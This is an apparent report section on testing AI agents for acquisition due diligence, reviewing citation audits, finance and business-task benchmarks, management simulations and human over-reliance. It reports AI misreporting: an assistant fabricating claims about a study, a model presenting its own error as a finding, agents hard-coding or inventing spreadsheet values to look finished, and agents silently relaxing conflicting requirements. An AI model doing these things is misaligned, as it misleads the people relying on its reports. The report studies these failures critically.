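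Whether an audit would catch this depends on its scoring rule. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) uses two. Under "citation precision", a citation passes if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence, so all three citations pass. "Claim coverage" requires the cited sources to support every claim in the sentence, so this sentence should fail if the grader notices the two company names. The grader instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) fit this case better because they allow several sources to jointly support a claim but don't allow the grader to fill in a missing premise.

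Models make this kind of mistake with real filings too. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 540 questions about 2,163 US regulatory documents. When asked how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but as the holding of a single firm in the group; the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

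A program checked, among other things, whether each number's digits matched the cited source and whether the number referred to the right entity, period, unit and concept. Of the claims that failed any check, 67.5% to 81.8% had the right digits but the wrong meaning. A reviewer who only confirms that the number is on the cited page would therefore accept at least two-thirds of the faulty claims. On group totals, about 91% of claims passed the check on digits, but fewer than half passed the check on meaning, partly because the search step often could not fetch all the necessary passages.

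Agents also seem to fail more often at combining evidence than at finding it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) examined 20 randomly chosen logs of agents' work and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of search or source selection in six. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment worked, even after retrieving the review that contradicted that claim.

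### How often citations fail

Published reports have cited sources that do not exist, but current models mostly cite real ones. Several audits have therefore tested whether the sources support the text. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public search and research tools on 303 questions, some on debate topics and others from experts' own fields. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, 2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers citations to biomedical papers. The audit most like an acquisition review is *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), in which four agents wrote memos on 30 listed companies over 12 quarters, using only a fixed folder of official documents for each.

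| Audit | Sample | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five tools in deep-research mode | Model judge; correlation of 0.62 with people on 100 checks | 12.5% to 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Model judge, adjusted after people reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts | 23% to 61% of cited claims failed the fact check |
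| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations that led to a real paper | Model judges | 37% supported the claim, 47% did so partly and 16% did not |
| Luo and colleagues | 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos | Rule-based program; people confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions | 1.2% to 1.8% of claims contradicted the documents |

The results range from about 1% to nearly 98% partly because the audits count different things. Luo and colleagues counted only claims that the documents contradict, while the others counted claims that the sources fail to support. In the memos from Luo and colleagues' audit, the program could fully verify only 41% to 59% of the checkable claims, although it partly verified most of the rest. By that stricter standard, the memos look similar to the PwC reports, in which 39% to 77% of cited claims passed.

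The measured share of unsupported citations also depends heavily on the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same answers to research questions. The most lenient found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest up to 18%. Neither figure is reliable by itself. On claims that people had labelled, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the sound citations, so it probably also flagged many sound citations in the research answers. The most lenient accepted 90% of the sound citations but also 46% of the bad ones.

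Some of the figures also need caution. Perplexity's 97.5% in *DeepTRACE* seems inconsistent with the finding that 58% of the same tool's citations were accurate. The two figures can both be correct if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. The judge classed more than three-quarters of the tool's statements that way. The PwC audit may overstate failures because its software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. The audit also excludes tools that cite a company's internal documents.

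In the same audit, Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make, a test that matters more for a folder of 200 documents. With a limit of two calls, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited claims passed the fact check, compared with only 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic, so a reader who clicked a few links to check only for these things would not have noticed the decline. The researchers attribute it to information overload, though reports based on more sources may also make more ambitious claims.

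### One bad claim in a good memo

An error rate below 2% of claims can still matter because a reader relies on the whole memo. In the study by Luo and colleagues, memos contained 54 claims on average, and between 37% and 41% of the memos, depending on the agent, had at least one claim that the documents contradicted.

If errors were independent, as in the calculation for Marlow's 20 facts, about 47% of the Claude agent's memos would have at least one (50 claims per memo, 1.28% of them wrong). The observed share was 41%. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (63 claims per memo, 1.77% wrong), the figure would be 68%, but only 37% of its memos had an error, because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Its faulty memos had about three errors each, compared with about 1.5 for the other agents. Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of faulty memos, so a firm's choice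 of tool could depend on which of these figures it compares.

The count gives a trivial slip the same weight as an error serious enough to stop a deal. It also misses some serious errors. When a memo presented an event from after the reporting period as fact, the program often labelled the claim "unverified" because no sentence in the folder contradicted it. The paper describes a human review of the "verified" label, but its November 2026 version still has placeholders instead of results, so the number of wrong claims the program accepted is unknown.

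### Workbooks that nobody can audit

Marlow's valuation has to be calculated, so it will not appear on any page. Tracing a calculated figure requires a formula that leads back to the inputs. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents provide such formulas. In its 25 tasks, an agent operates a computer, gathers company filings and builds a financial model, such as the spreadsheet behind a merger or a leveraged buyout. Finance professionals graded ten of the tasks.

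The agents extracted and summarised facts well, but their spreadsheets were often impossible to audit. They typed in fixed numbers where formulas belonged, so the spreadsheets looked finished but could not be updated. If the buyer of Marlow corrected the revenue at risk from 38% to 9% in such a file, the valuation would not change. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with missing labels and white text, to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. Some balance sheets balanced only because the agent had invented implausible values.

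Human experts scored 77.2% on average, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The graders also judged that starting again would be quicker than repairing the spreadsheet for one of the experts' ten, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish GPT-5.4 from the experts on this measure, but Opus 4.6's result shows a clear weakness. Both models now have successors.

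Reviewing took more than 2.5 hours per task, and building a spreadsheet by hand took 18.3. If a person reviews every file and rebuilds the unusable ones, a usable spreadsheet takes about 6 hours of skilled work with GPT-5.4, 13 with Opus 4.6 and 23 without an agent, not counting smaller repairs. Thorough review therefore uses up only part of the time an agent saves, at least for an analyst who would otherwise have built the whole file.

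### Invented explanations and real reasons

On 3 September 2026, Sánchez was preparing the data-room audit with help from Claude Fable 5, one of the models under test. In several replies, the model gave accurate tables from the result files along with three unsupported claims about the study. It wrongly described what a script was for, wrote that the study had no test with long chains of look-ups, and based a mock hostile review on an unverified account of which models took part. After Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the files, the model wrote that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the claims.

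This single case can't be used to estimate any model's error rate, but it shows how a partial check can mislead. A reviewer who verified only the tables would have found nothing wrong, and nothing in the tone of the false statements suggested they were wrong. The files proved the statements false. The model's confession is weak evidence by itself, since models tend to agree with a user who challenges them.

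An explanation can also describe the documents accurately without being what produced the answer. There is little direct evidence on this for business recommendations. The closest is a 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). They traced how a model that answers from retrieved passages works, and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A model could therefore write a sentence from its training and add a suitable-looking passage afterwards. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), researchers cannot reconstruct from a finished manuscript which passages influenced which claims, or how the model weighed conflicting evidence.

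A buyer can still test a stated reason without examining the model's internals. Suppose the tool advises against buying Marlow and gives the side letter as its main reason. The buyer can remove the side letter from a copy of the folder and run the tool several more times. If it keeps advising against the purchase and now gives a different main reason, the side letter was not necessary for the advice. The side letter may still have been the main reason originally, because two problems can each be enough to rule out a deal. But renegotiating it is unlikely to change the recommendation.

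### Checking every claim by hand

An average memo contains 54 claims in about 1,000 words. If checking each claim takes three minutes, which is only a guess, a person would need about 2.7 hours to check them all. A report on 200 documents would be much longer than a memo. *FinVerify* (2026) notes that checking the evidence agents cite remains time-consuming for advisers who screen merger candidates.

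Spot checks take less time than a full check but often miss errors. If one of 54 claims is wrong, checking ten at random finds it 19% of the time. It is better to check every claim that could change the decision, even though some take longer than three minutes. For a synthesis such as the sentence about Harrow, the reviewer has to open all three files and consider what else would have to be true for the sentence to hold.

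Exact quotations speed up audits because a program can confirm that the words are on the page. LEXI, the German law-firm tool, requires them. But a genuine quotation may support only part of a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested three small OpenAI models on clinical claims and kept only quotations that had passed the word-for-word check. A model judge rated the quotations as fully supporting the claim in 36% to 79% of cases, depending on the model tested. On a more lenient standard, 87% to almost 100% passed. For GPT-5.4 mini, full support fell from 77% for sentences under 25 words to about 52% for sentences of 35 words or more. A firm could therefore reasonably require its tool to write short sentences with one claim each.

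Even a perfect check of every claim cannot find an omission, such as a side letter that the report never mentions.

### Showing the gaps

Marking missing figures openly addresses one kind of omission. The venture-capital framework of May 2026, for example, prints "Not Found" for them. Alexandrou and Pramatari had the tool look for a company's accounts in the Greek business registry, then in commercial databases if the company had no registry number, so an analyst can tell whether a figure is official, commercial or missing. They argue that a missing figure does less harm than a plausible one that nobody can verify. That is sensible, but they have not measured whether the entries prevent errors.

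An agent can also report that a figure is missing when the source gives it. All four agents in the study by Luo and colleagues had instructions to write that a figure was not disclosed instead of guessing. Codex did so wrongly 132 times, and these errors made up a third of its contradicted claims. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, it reported in three places that growth in comparable sales was not disclosed, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. Qwen made this mistake twice and the other two agents never did, so how well this safeguard works can depend on the tool.

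For each flag, the reviewer has to search the folder or ask the seller, which is a small effort compared with the harm that relying on an invented figure could do. But the method only covers items that the tool was set up to find. A report with a line for 2024 revenue will show when that figure is missing, but it won't show that a side letter is missing if nobody expected one and the report has no line for it.

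### A second model as checker

A second model can read every claim in minutes and refer the doubtful ones to a person. In a legal test, *GANDR* (2026), two law-trained annotators agreed with about 80% of such a checker's objections, and the checker caught 87.5% of the claims they questioned. The sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, so in an ordinary report, where most claims pass, the checker would probably miss a larger share of the questionable ones. The checker also could not detect claims lost when the software split the text into pieces.

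Language models tend to be too lenient as checkers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims, and a model agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Krumdick and colleagues found that a model judge overrated the agents' spreadsheets. Its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.20 when it used general guidelines, and at 0.62 when it used the experts' detailed scoring guide.

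Using several checkers still leaves doubt about whether a source supports a claim. Goo and colleagues compared three checkers on 300 cited sentences and found that 60% to 80% of the citations one checker flagged passed another. The earlier tests of agreement between vendors showed that models also share some errors, so a wrong claim may pass every checker.

Goo and colleagues propose setting the checker's threshold from examples that people have labelled. The checker gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. The firm collects *n* citations known to be unsupported, sorts them from the lowest score to the highest, and uses the score in position

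*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up,

where *α* is the share of bad citations it is willing to miss. With 99 examples and *α* = 10%, *k* is 90. A person then reviews every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. If new bad citations resemble the examples, this catches at least 90% of them on average.

In the researchers' test, a target of catching 90% of bad citations meant sending a person about 3% to 6% of the citations written by two research systems. For a memo with 54 cited claims, that is two or three. However, the researchers set the threshold using easy examples, in which the cited passage was the wrong part of a paper. When the passage was on topic but did not support the claim, the threshold caught only 37% of the bad citations. The sentence about Harrow is of this harder kind. Recalibrating on hard examples restores the 90% catch rate, but people must first label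 those examples and then review more citations.

A model can also recheck its own work, with mixed results. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), such checks rejected 21 of 26 wrong claims about research papers, but also three of 12 correct ones. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) suggests that new evidence matters more than rechecking alone. The models it tested corrected all 33 unsupported claims after receiving evidence against them, and changed none when the check returned no information. In a separate experiment with automatic checking, 21 of 64 answers contained unsupported claims, and the check reduced the number of errors by ten without making any correct answer wrong.

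A checker for Marlow therefore needs access to the data room as well as the finished report, and a more specific task than confirming the citations. If it were asked which company signed the side letter and how much that company buys, it would have to look up Harrow Water Ltd's 9%, and a reviewer could then see that the 38% figure is for the group.

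## Benchmarks of complete business tasks

A report on Marlow can cite a sound source for every claim and still make the wrong recommendation, because the tool may give findings the wrong weight. Single-question tests rarely check this weighting, since the evaluator has already chosen the question and the answer is usually one figure or one clause. A director is more likely to write "Should we buy this company?" and leave the tool to determine which questions that involves.

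Benchmarks of complete tasks come closer to this situation. Their briefs come from real firms and often omit requirements that seemed too obvious to write down. The files are as mixed as those in a data room, and professionals help define a good result. FrontierFinance, in which finance professionals graded spreadsheets, is one such benchmark, but others cover a wider range of work.

### Ninety-four tasks from seven companies

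In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. They spent about a month with each company because the first description of a task usually left out most of the difficulty. For example, one company said it needed to convert Word documents into data files, but meetings revealed that the task required four linked steps of reasoning about the schedule of a clinical trial.

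The tasks cover recruitment, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. In one finance task, the agent reads a start-up's business plan and writes an eight-section report on its market. Lu and colleagues estimate that skilled people would need 2,420 hours for all the tasks, or about 26 hours each, whereas the best agent took 14 minutes on average. The hours are rough because a language model estimated them before experts corrected them, and in one field the experts cut the estimate by two-thirds.

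The researchers tested complete agent products instead of models alone. A product such as Claude Code supplies the model's instructions, opens files for it and runs its programs. They tested 14 pairings of product and model, using the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the six fields, and the last column averages all six.

| Product | Model | Recruitment | Finance | Procurement | All six fields |
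|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.9 | 70.4 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 54.7 | 65.4 | 50.8 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5 | 31.9 | 51.2 | 66.4 | 48.7 |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2.5 | 20.2 | 47.8 | 35.0 | 43.9 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax M2.5 | 26.0 | 52.6 | 39.4 | 40.9 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.2 | 26.6 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 39.5 |
| Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2 | 46.0 | 79.0 | 53.5 |
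| Codex | GLM-5 | 24.4 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 49.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 27.4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 35.4 | 47.3 | 30.9 | 43.1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 88.1 | 61.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | GPT-5.2 | 32.0 | 63.4 | 74.0 | 54.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 3 Pro | 28.3 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 88.1 | 61.9 |

Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex. The gap was wider in finance, the field closest to an acquisition, where Opus 4.6 scored 70 in Claude Code and 46 in Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39 and 63 in finance, so Opus 4.6 was better in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 was better in Codex. A firm therefore has to test the model in the product that its staff will use.

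Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Lu and colleagues repeated the test for only one pairing, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which they ran three times. They report a 95% interval of ±1.8 points for its overall score, but 1.8 points is one standard deviation, and a 95% interval from three runs would be about ±4.5 points. The 11-point spread is too large to be explained by run-to-run variation alone, but the 2.6-point gap between Claude Code and Cursor may be due entirely to it.

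The grading may also have favoured Opus 4.6, the top scorer, because it was the model judge for about half of the tasks and models tend to favour their own writing. Two experts rechecked 1,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 85% and 90% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other. In each of the three products that ran both Opus 4.6 and other models, Opus 4.6 also led in procurement, where a program does most of the scoring. Favouritism may have raised its score a little but cannot account for the whole lead.

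### Choosing components and choosing interns

Most of the procurement tasks give the agent a catalogue of 2,000 electronic board cards with prices and a document describing what the system must do. The agent has to find the cheapest combination that meets every requirement. A program can check the whole answer, and an answer that breaks even one requirement fails.

In a typical recruitment task, the agent reads 24 résumés for an internship and picks six candidates to interview. Some criteria are easy to check, such as an earlier internship of more than three months, and others are vague, such as a passion for new technology. The score depends on how well the agent's list matches the company's real shortlist.

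Recruitment scores ran from 20 to 39 and procurement scores from 31 to 88. The difference in skill is larger than the difference in scores because random choice does better in recruitment. Picking six of the 24 résumés at random would match 1.5 names on a six-name shortlist on average, for a score of 25. If the other recruitment tasks are similar, the best pairing beat random choice by only 14 points and several did no better than random. In procurement, random choice would almost never find the cheapest valid set among 2,000 cards, so even a score of 31 takes skill.

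The agents may still have chosen good interns, because the benchmark treats the company recruiters' decisions as the right answer, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Another recruiter might also have matched only three or four of the six names, but the benchmark didn't test one. Other results from the recruitment tasks are better evidence that judgement is the weak point. Agents scored two to three times higher on tasks with countable requirements, such as five years of Python experience, than on tasks that asked about leadership or cultural fit. They also changed the weight of a criterion from one candidate to the next, and rated each résumé separately instead of comparing them.

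A decision on Marlow needs both abilities. Adding up the debt resembles the procurement tasks, and judging whether the managers will stay and run the company well resembles the recruitment tasks. The German law firm's tool, LEXI, splits the work the same way: it extracts the facts, and lawyers make every risk rating.

The high procurement scores also leave out a serious fault. When no solution existed because the requirements conflicted, most of the agents' answers offered a "best effort" solution instead of reporting the conflict. Suppose Marlow's buyer asks for a financing plan with at most 8 million of debt, no new shareholders and 5 million left in cash. If no plan meets all three conditions, a tool with this fault might relax one without saying so and return a plan that looks complete. The buyer would then proceed with a deal that breaks its own conditions.

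### Swapped figures and missing bad news

Lu and colleagues also read through about 130 results to find out why agents failed. Agents sometimes put the right number in the wrong place, for example by reading the revenues of two companies correctly and then swapping them in a table. About 5% of entries were in the wrong place in tasks with fewer than 20 data points, and about 25% in tasks with more than 100. At that rough rate, a table of 120 rents would have about 30 in the wrong place.

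Swapped entries are hard to catch because, like the misassigned figures in *NumTrace*, they match numbers in the documents exactly. Checking the arithmetic does not expose them either, since two swapped rents still add up to the same total. A reviewer has to compare the numbers with their labels row by row.

The agents also treated all sources as equally reliable. When a press release and an official filing gave different figures, they did not consistently prefer the filing, although a finance professional would. They gave more weight to documents they read later, and sometimes left out important information from an early file even though their logs showed they had opened it. A buyer can test for this order effect by giving the tool Marlow's folders in reverse order and checking whether its advice changes.

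The agents also missed bad news. In a task about AI start-ups, no model reported the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent failure. The agents searched for phrases such as "AI agent startups 2025", which mostly returned announcements of new funding, and none searched for failures or bankruptcies. Leaving out bad news pushes a recommendation towards "go". Marlow's brief could list lawsuits, missed payments, cancelled contracts and staff departures as separate items to search for, so that the tool does not depend on a general search to find them.

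Some of the long reports contradicted themselves. One gave the total market as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later, though each passage was plausible by itself. The model created this conflict itself, whereas tests with planted contradictions measure whether a model notices a conflict between its sources.

### A forest project, graded by a model and by an expert

Trusting the wrong document can change a recommendation. Jannibelli, Luo and colleagues in Zurich found this when they built GRAIDY, a prototype tool for Xilva, a company that assesses forest investments. In *Using Large Language Models for the Assessment of Sustainable Forest Investment Projects*, they tested it on 23 documents about a South American project in which a timber company planned to stop logging most of its forests and manage them for their environmental benefits.

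GRAIDY cut the documents into 5,046 overlapping passages and retrieved those that best matched a question on each of 12 topics, such as natural hazards and corruption. GPT-4 summarised the retrieved passages, listed the evidence for and against the project and gave a grade from 0 to 5. An expert in forest ecology graded the same topics using Xilva's usual method.

The two sets of grades were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. With only twelve pairs of grades, however, this result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5. The comparison was also uneven because GRAIDY, unlike the expert, could not consult outside sources. The errors on particular topics are therefore more informative than the correlation.

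On labour conditions, the expert found repeated accounts of poor treatment in the audit reports. GRAIDY missed these and cited only documents by the project's owners, which described good conditions. The search may have failed because the audit reports were in Spanish and laid out as tables. On natural hazards, GRAIDY reported that tornadoes were the only hazard and gave the top grade of 5, even though its own list of negative evidence included the lack of any plan for tornadoes. The expert gave a 3, after an outside database showed a high risk of floods.

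Jannibelli and colleagues found no invented facts in GRAIDY's summaries, so checking only for invented claims would not have revealed that the report missed the labour problems. The citations were correct for only six of the 12 topics. For several others, GRAIDY gave a page number without a file name, so readers could not tell which of the 23 files it was citing.

The tool found a few facts that the expert had missed, and all four Xilva experts considered its search and summaries useful, but none considered its grades usable. The study covers one project and an old model, and a current model would probably handle Spanish tables better. A better model is less likely to resolve the expert's complaint about credibility. The tool must distinguish an owner's claim of good conditions, which needs checking, from an auditor's report of bad ones, which should be taken seriously. The researchers suggest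 labelling every file by its origin, an easy step that Marlow's buyer could also take.

### Running a lender for eleven years

Simulations show the consequences of following a model's advice, which graded reports do not. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of an invented consumer lender's finances for 132 simulated months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. If it runs out of cash, the simulation ends and the model scores zero.

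Each month, the model may take one of three actions. It can close the books, which gives an accurate picture of the company's finances, request new money as debt or shares, or do nothing. It can't close the books and raise money in the same month. A request may fail, and if it succeeds, the company receives 70% to 100% of the amount after a delay of one to six months. A model that waits until cash is short has usually waited too long. The final score for a company that survives is

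5 × revenue in the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of information requests.

Only 16% of the runs reached the end, though this figure appears to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. Five of the 11 models failed in every run. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy worsened and companies without a reserve ran out of money.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 examined the company at the start and then did almost nothing, passing in 99.1% of months. Qwen3.5-397B kept requesting forecasts and market analyses but did not act on them in time. It never closed the books, so its plans rested on old figures, and it put off raising money until its cash was nearly gone.

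Two senior finance professionals both survived and had an average score of $152.2 million, compared with $78.8 million for the best model, Qwen3.5-9B. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up more than $150 million in cash within about 20 months. They rarely sought funding, but 75% of their requests succeeded, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B. Their lead may partly reflect familiarity with the simulator, because two experts with the same years of experience had checked its accounts beforehand. If these were the same people, they had already seen how a run unfolds.

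In this study, the small model Qwen3.5-9B survived four of five runs, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived one. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if both models were equally good, so the result doesn't show that small models make better finance chiefs. It is much stronger evidence that skill in answering finance questions does not guarantee sound decisions over many months.

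### Dividing capital between business units

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, gave models a decision with more conflicting advice. The model acts as chief executive of an invented company with three to five business units and decides how much capital to move between them. It sees its own earlier decisions and the views of the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who have different information and goals. There are 13 scenarios involving seven companies.

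A program scores each plan on whether it obeys the rules, balances the advisers' concerns, takes account of past decisions and moves a suitable amount of money. The best of five models, Gemma-4-27B, scored 73.86 out of 100 overall, and the worst, Nemotron-9B, scored 63.87. All five did best at obeying the rules (79 to 93 points) and worst or nearly worst at choosing how much money to move (58 to 70). Of the 65 plans, 21 were too cautious by the benchmark's standard and only five broke a hard rule.

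In one scenario, a company had a promising technology unit but only 8.2 months of cash. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25% of the capital into growth, and the finance chief warned that a large shift could trigger a review by the lenders. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, following the marketing chief almost entirely, and scored 54. In another, the market for a unit the company had been funding shrank by 35%. The same model moved only 3%, because it still judged that the unit had long-term potential, and scored 35. The model took too much risk in the first case and kept too closely to an old plan in the second, so a buyer could not correct it simply by asking for more caution.

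The scores depend heavily on the designers' opinion of how bold a company should be. In the technology scenario, the technology chief said the unit could absorb only 6 percentage points more capital without new infrastructure. Nemotron-9B moved 6% in total and scored 61, while GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. A reasonable board might have preferred the smaller move. Dai and colleagues cite a McKinsey analysis in which companies that shifted more capital between units created more value, but healthy companies may also find it easier to shift capital. Some caution is correct for Marlow, where a failure costs more than twice what a success brings in.

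The ranking of the models is weak evidence too. Each model attempted each scenario once, and only three scenarios were in the hardest category. Nemotron-9B, which ranked last overall, scored 85.75 on those three, while Gemma-4-27B scored 64.23. Most of the models were small. No people took the test, so it is unknown whether executives would do better.

In both simulations, the models tended to do too little, whereas the office agents tested by Liu and colleagues often went ahead when they should have stopped. These findings are compatible because the office agents had been told to complete a task, so carrying on was the default, while the models in the simulations could pass or make a small change and still give a valid answer. A tool for Marlow may therefore lean towards "go" if the brief is "prepare this acquisition" and towards "no-go" if the brief is "find reasons for concern". None of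 these studies tested this directly, but a buyer can try both briefs on the same folder.

### Scoring advice against what really happened

A simulator's designers decide what counts as success. An evaluator can avoid this by using real cases with known outcomes, such as start-ups that sought investment in 2018. The evaluator gives the model only documents from that time and compares its go/no-go advice with how the companies fared. Hu and Zhao similarly graded stock ratings against later returns. Scores from such tests are easy to misread.

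The first is the base rate, the share of all cases that succeed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 start-ups succeed. A tool that rejects all 1,000 is right 95% of the time but useless, because it finds none of the successes. Another tool approves 100 start-ups, of which 15 succeed. It is right only 88% of the time, because it wrongly approves 85 companies and misses 35 good ones. Accuracy alone would rank it below the tool that rejects everything, even though the companies it approves succeed three times as often as the average start-up.

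Evaluators sometimes avoid this problem by using equal numbers of successes and failures, but that distorts a different figure. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of successes that the tool approves and *f* the share of failures that it approves. The share of approved companies that succeed is then

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The useful tool approves 30% of successes and about 9% of failures. When half of the cases are successes, about 77% of those it approves succeed, which would seem to meet Marlow's threshold of 70%. Among ordinary start-ups, of which 5% succeed, only 15% of those it approves succeed.

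Whether 15% is good depends on the payoffs. An investor who loses 1 on a failure and gains 30 on a success needs only about a 3% chance of success to break even, so this tool would be very valuable to that investor, though ruinous for the buyer of Marlow. A benchmark score for start-up picks is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would judge acquisitions, unless the base rate and the payoffs are similar.

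The second reason is that the model's training text may include news from after 2018 that reveals which companies became famous. The model could then answer from recall instead of prediction. Suppose it recognises 40% of the companies and gets all of those right, but gets only 60% of the others right. Its score is 76% (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60%), although its accuracy on a new case like Marlow would be 60%. Recall would also make the model look better calibrated than it would be on new cases, since it can be both confident and right about companies whose outcomes were in its training text.

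Removing names helps, but other details can still identify a company. For example, a 2004 plan for a website connecting Harvard students is recognisable as Facebook's without the name. Han and colleagues used real economic data in their finance simulation, but removed the company's identity and replaced the years with codes so that a model could not use the date to prepare for the pandemic. The data still showed the economy's ups and downs, however, so a model might still identify the period.

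A test is safer if it uses only cases that ended after the model's training data was collected. But investments take years to succeed or fail, and the cases become unsuitable once a newer model has been trained on text about them. A firm can also check whether a model does much better on famous companies than on obscure ones, or ask it to name the company in an anonymized file. If the model can often name the company, its score probably depends partly on memorized information.

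A model's memory of past events would help it on a test of old cases, but it can also make its advice on current cases worse. In one task tested by Lu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had to report on a recent funding round of the legal-AI company Harvey, which had raised $160 million at a valuation of $8 billion. The model instead described an older round, with about $300 million raised at a valuation of about $3 billion, and didn't warn that the figures might be out of date.

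### Current models on real work

Most scores in these studies are for models that now have successors, and scores on different benchmarks cannot be compared. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the best model scored just 12% on a new benchmark that includes finance and law and has 206 tasks from 14 outside partners. The best pairing in *AlphaEval* scored 64.4, but the lower score on GDPx doesn't mean that models have become worse, because the tasks and scoring are different and GDPx was designed to be hard for the best models. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on GDPx, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

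The research group Epoch AI measures models against the standard it applies to its own staff. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

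Hong and colleagues point out that a task with a score of 65% is still a failed task, because someone has to find and repair the mistakes. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Similarly, an acquisition tool that could not open a third of Marlow's contracts might report that Marlow has few contracts.

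Models can do some tasks to an acceptable standard. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on those that required judgement. The recruitment and procurement scores show the same pattern.

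For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None met the employee standard, so even a top rank on that index does not mean a firm can use a model's work without review.

Epoch's tasks do not include acquisitions, but Marlow's buyer can copy the method. The firm could give the tool the documents from a past deal and have its lawyers mark the tool's report against the requirements they would set for a junior colleague. Lawyers should do the marking rather than a model, because a model may favour its own writing.

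## Experiments with managers who decide with a model's help

A lawyer who grades the tool's report on a past deal learns how good the report is. But in a live purchase, the director reads the report and then decides, and the decision can be better or worse than the advice. The director may accept a wrong recommendation, reject a right one, or become more confident without learning anything that justifies it.

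Researchers call the first mistake over-reliance and the second under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Suppose the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the director follows right advice with probability *r* and overrules wrong advice with probability *o*. Since a go/no-go decision has only two options, overruling wrong advice always gives the right decision. The director is then right in a share

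*ar* + (1 − *a*)*o*

of cases. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, a director who follows 95% of the right advice and overrules half of the wrong advice decides correctly 86% of the time. Now suppose a new version is right 85% of the time but writes so convincingly that the director follows 98% of the right advice and overrules only 10% of the wrong advice. The share of correct decisions falls to about 85%, even though the tool has improved.

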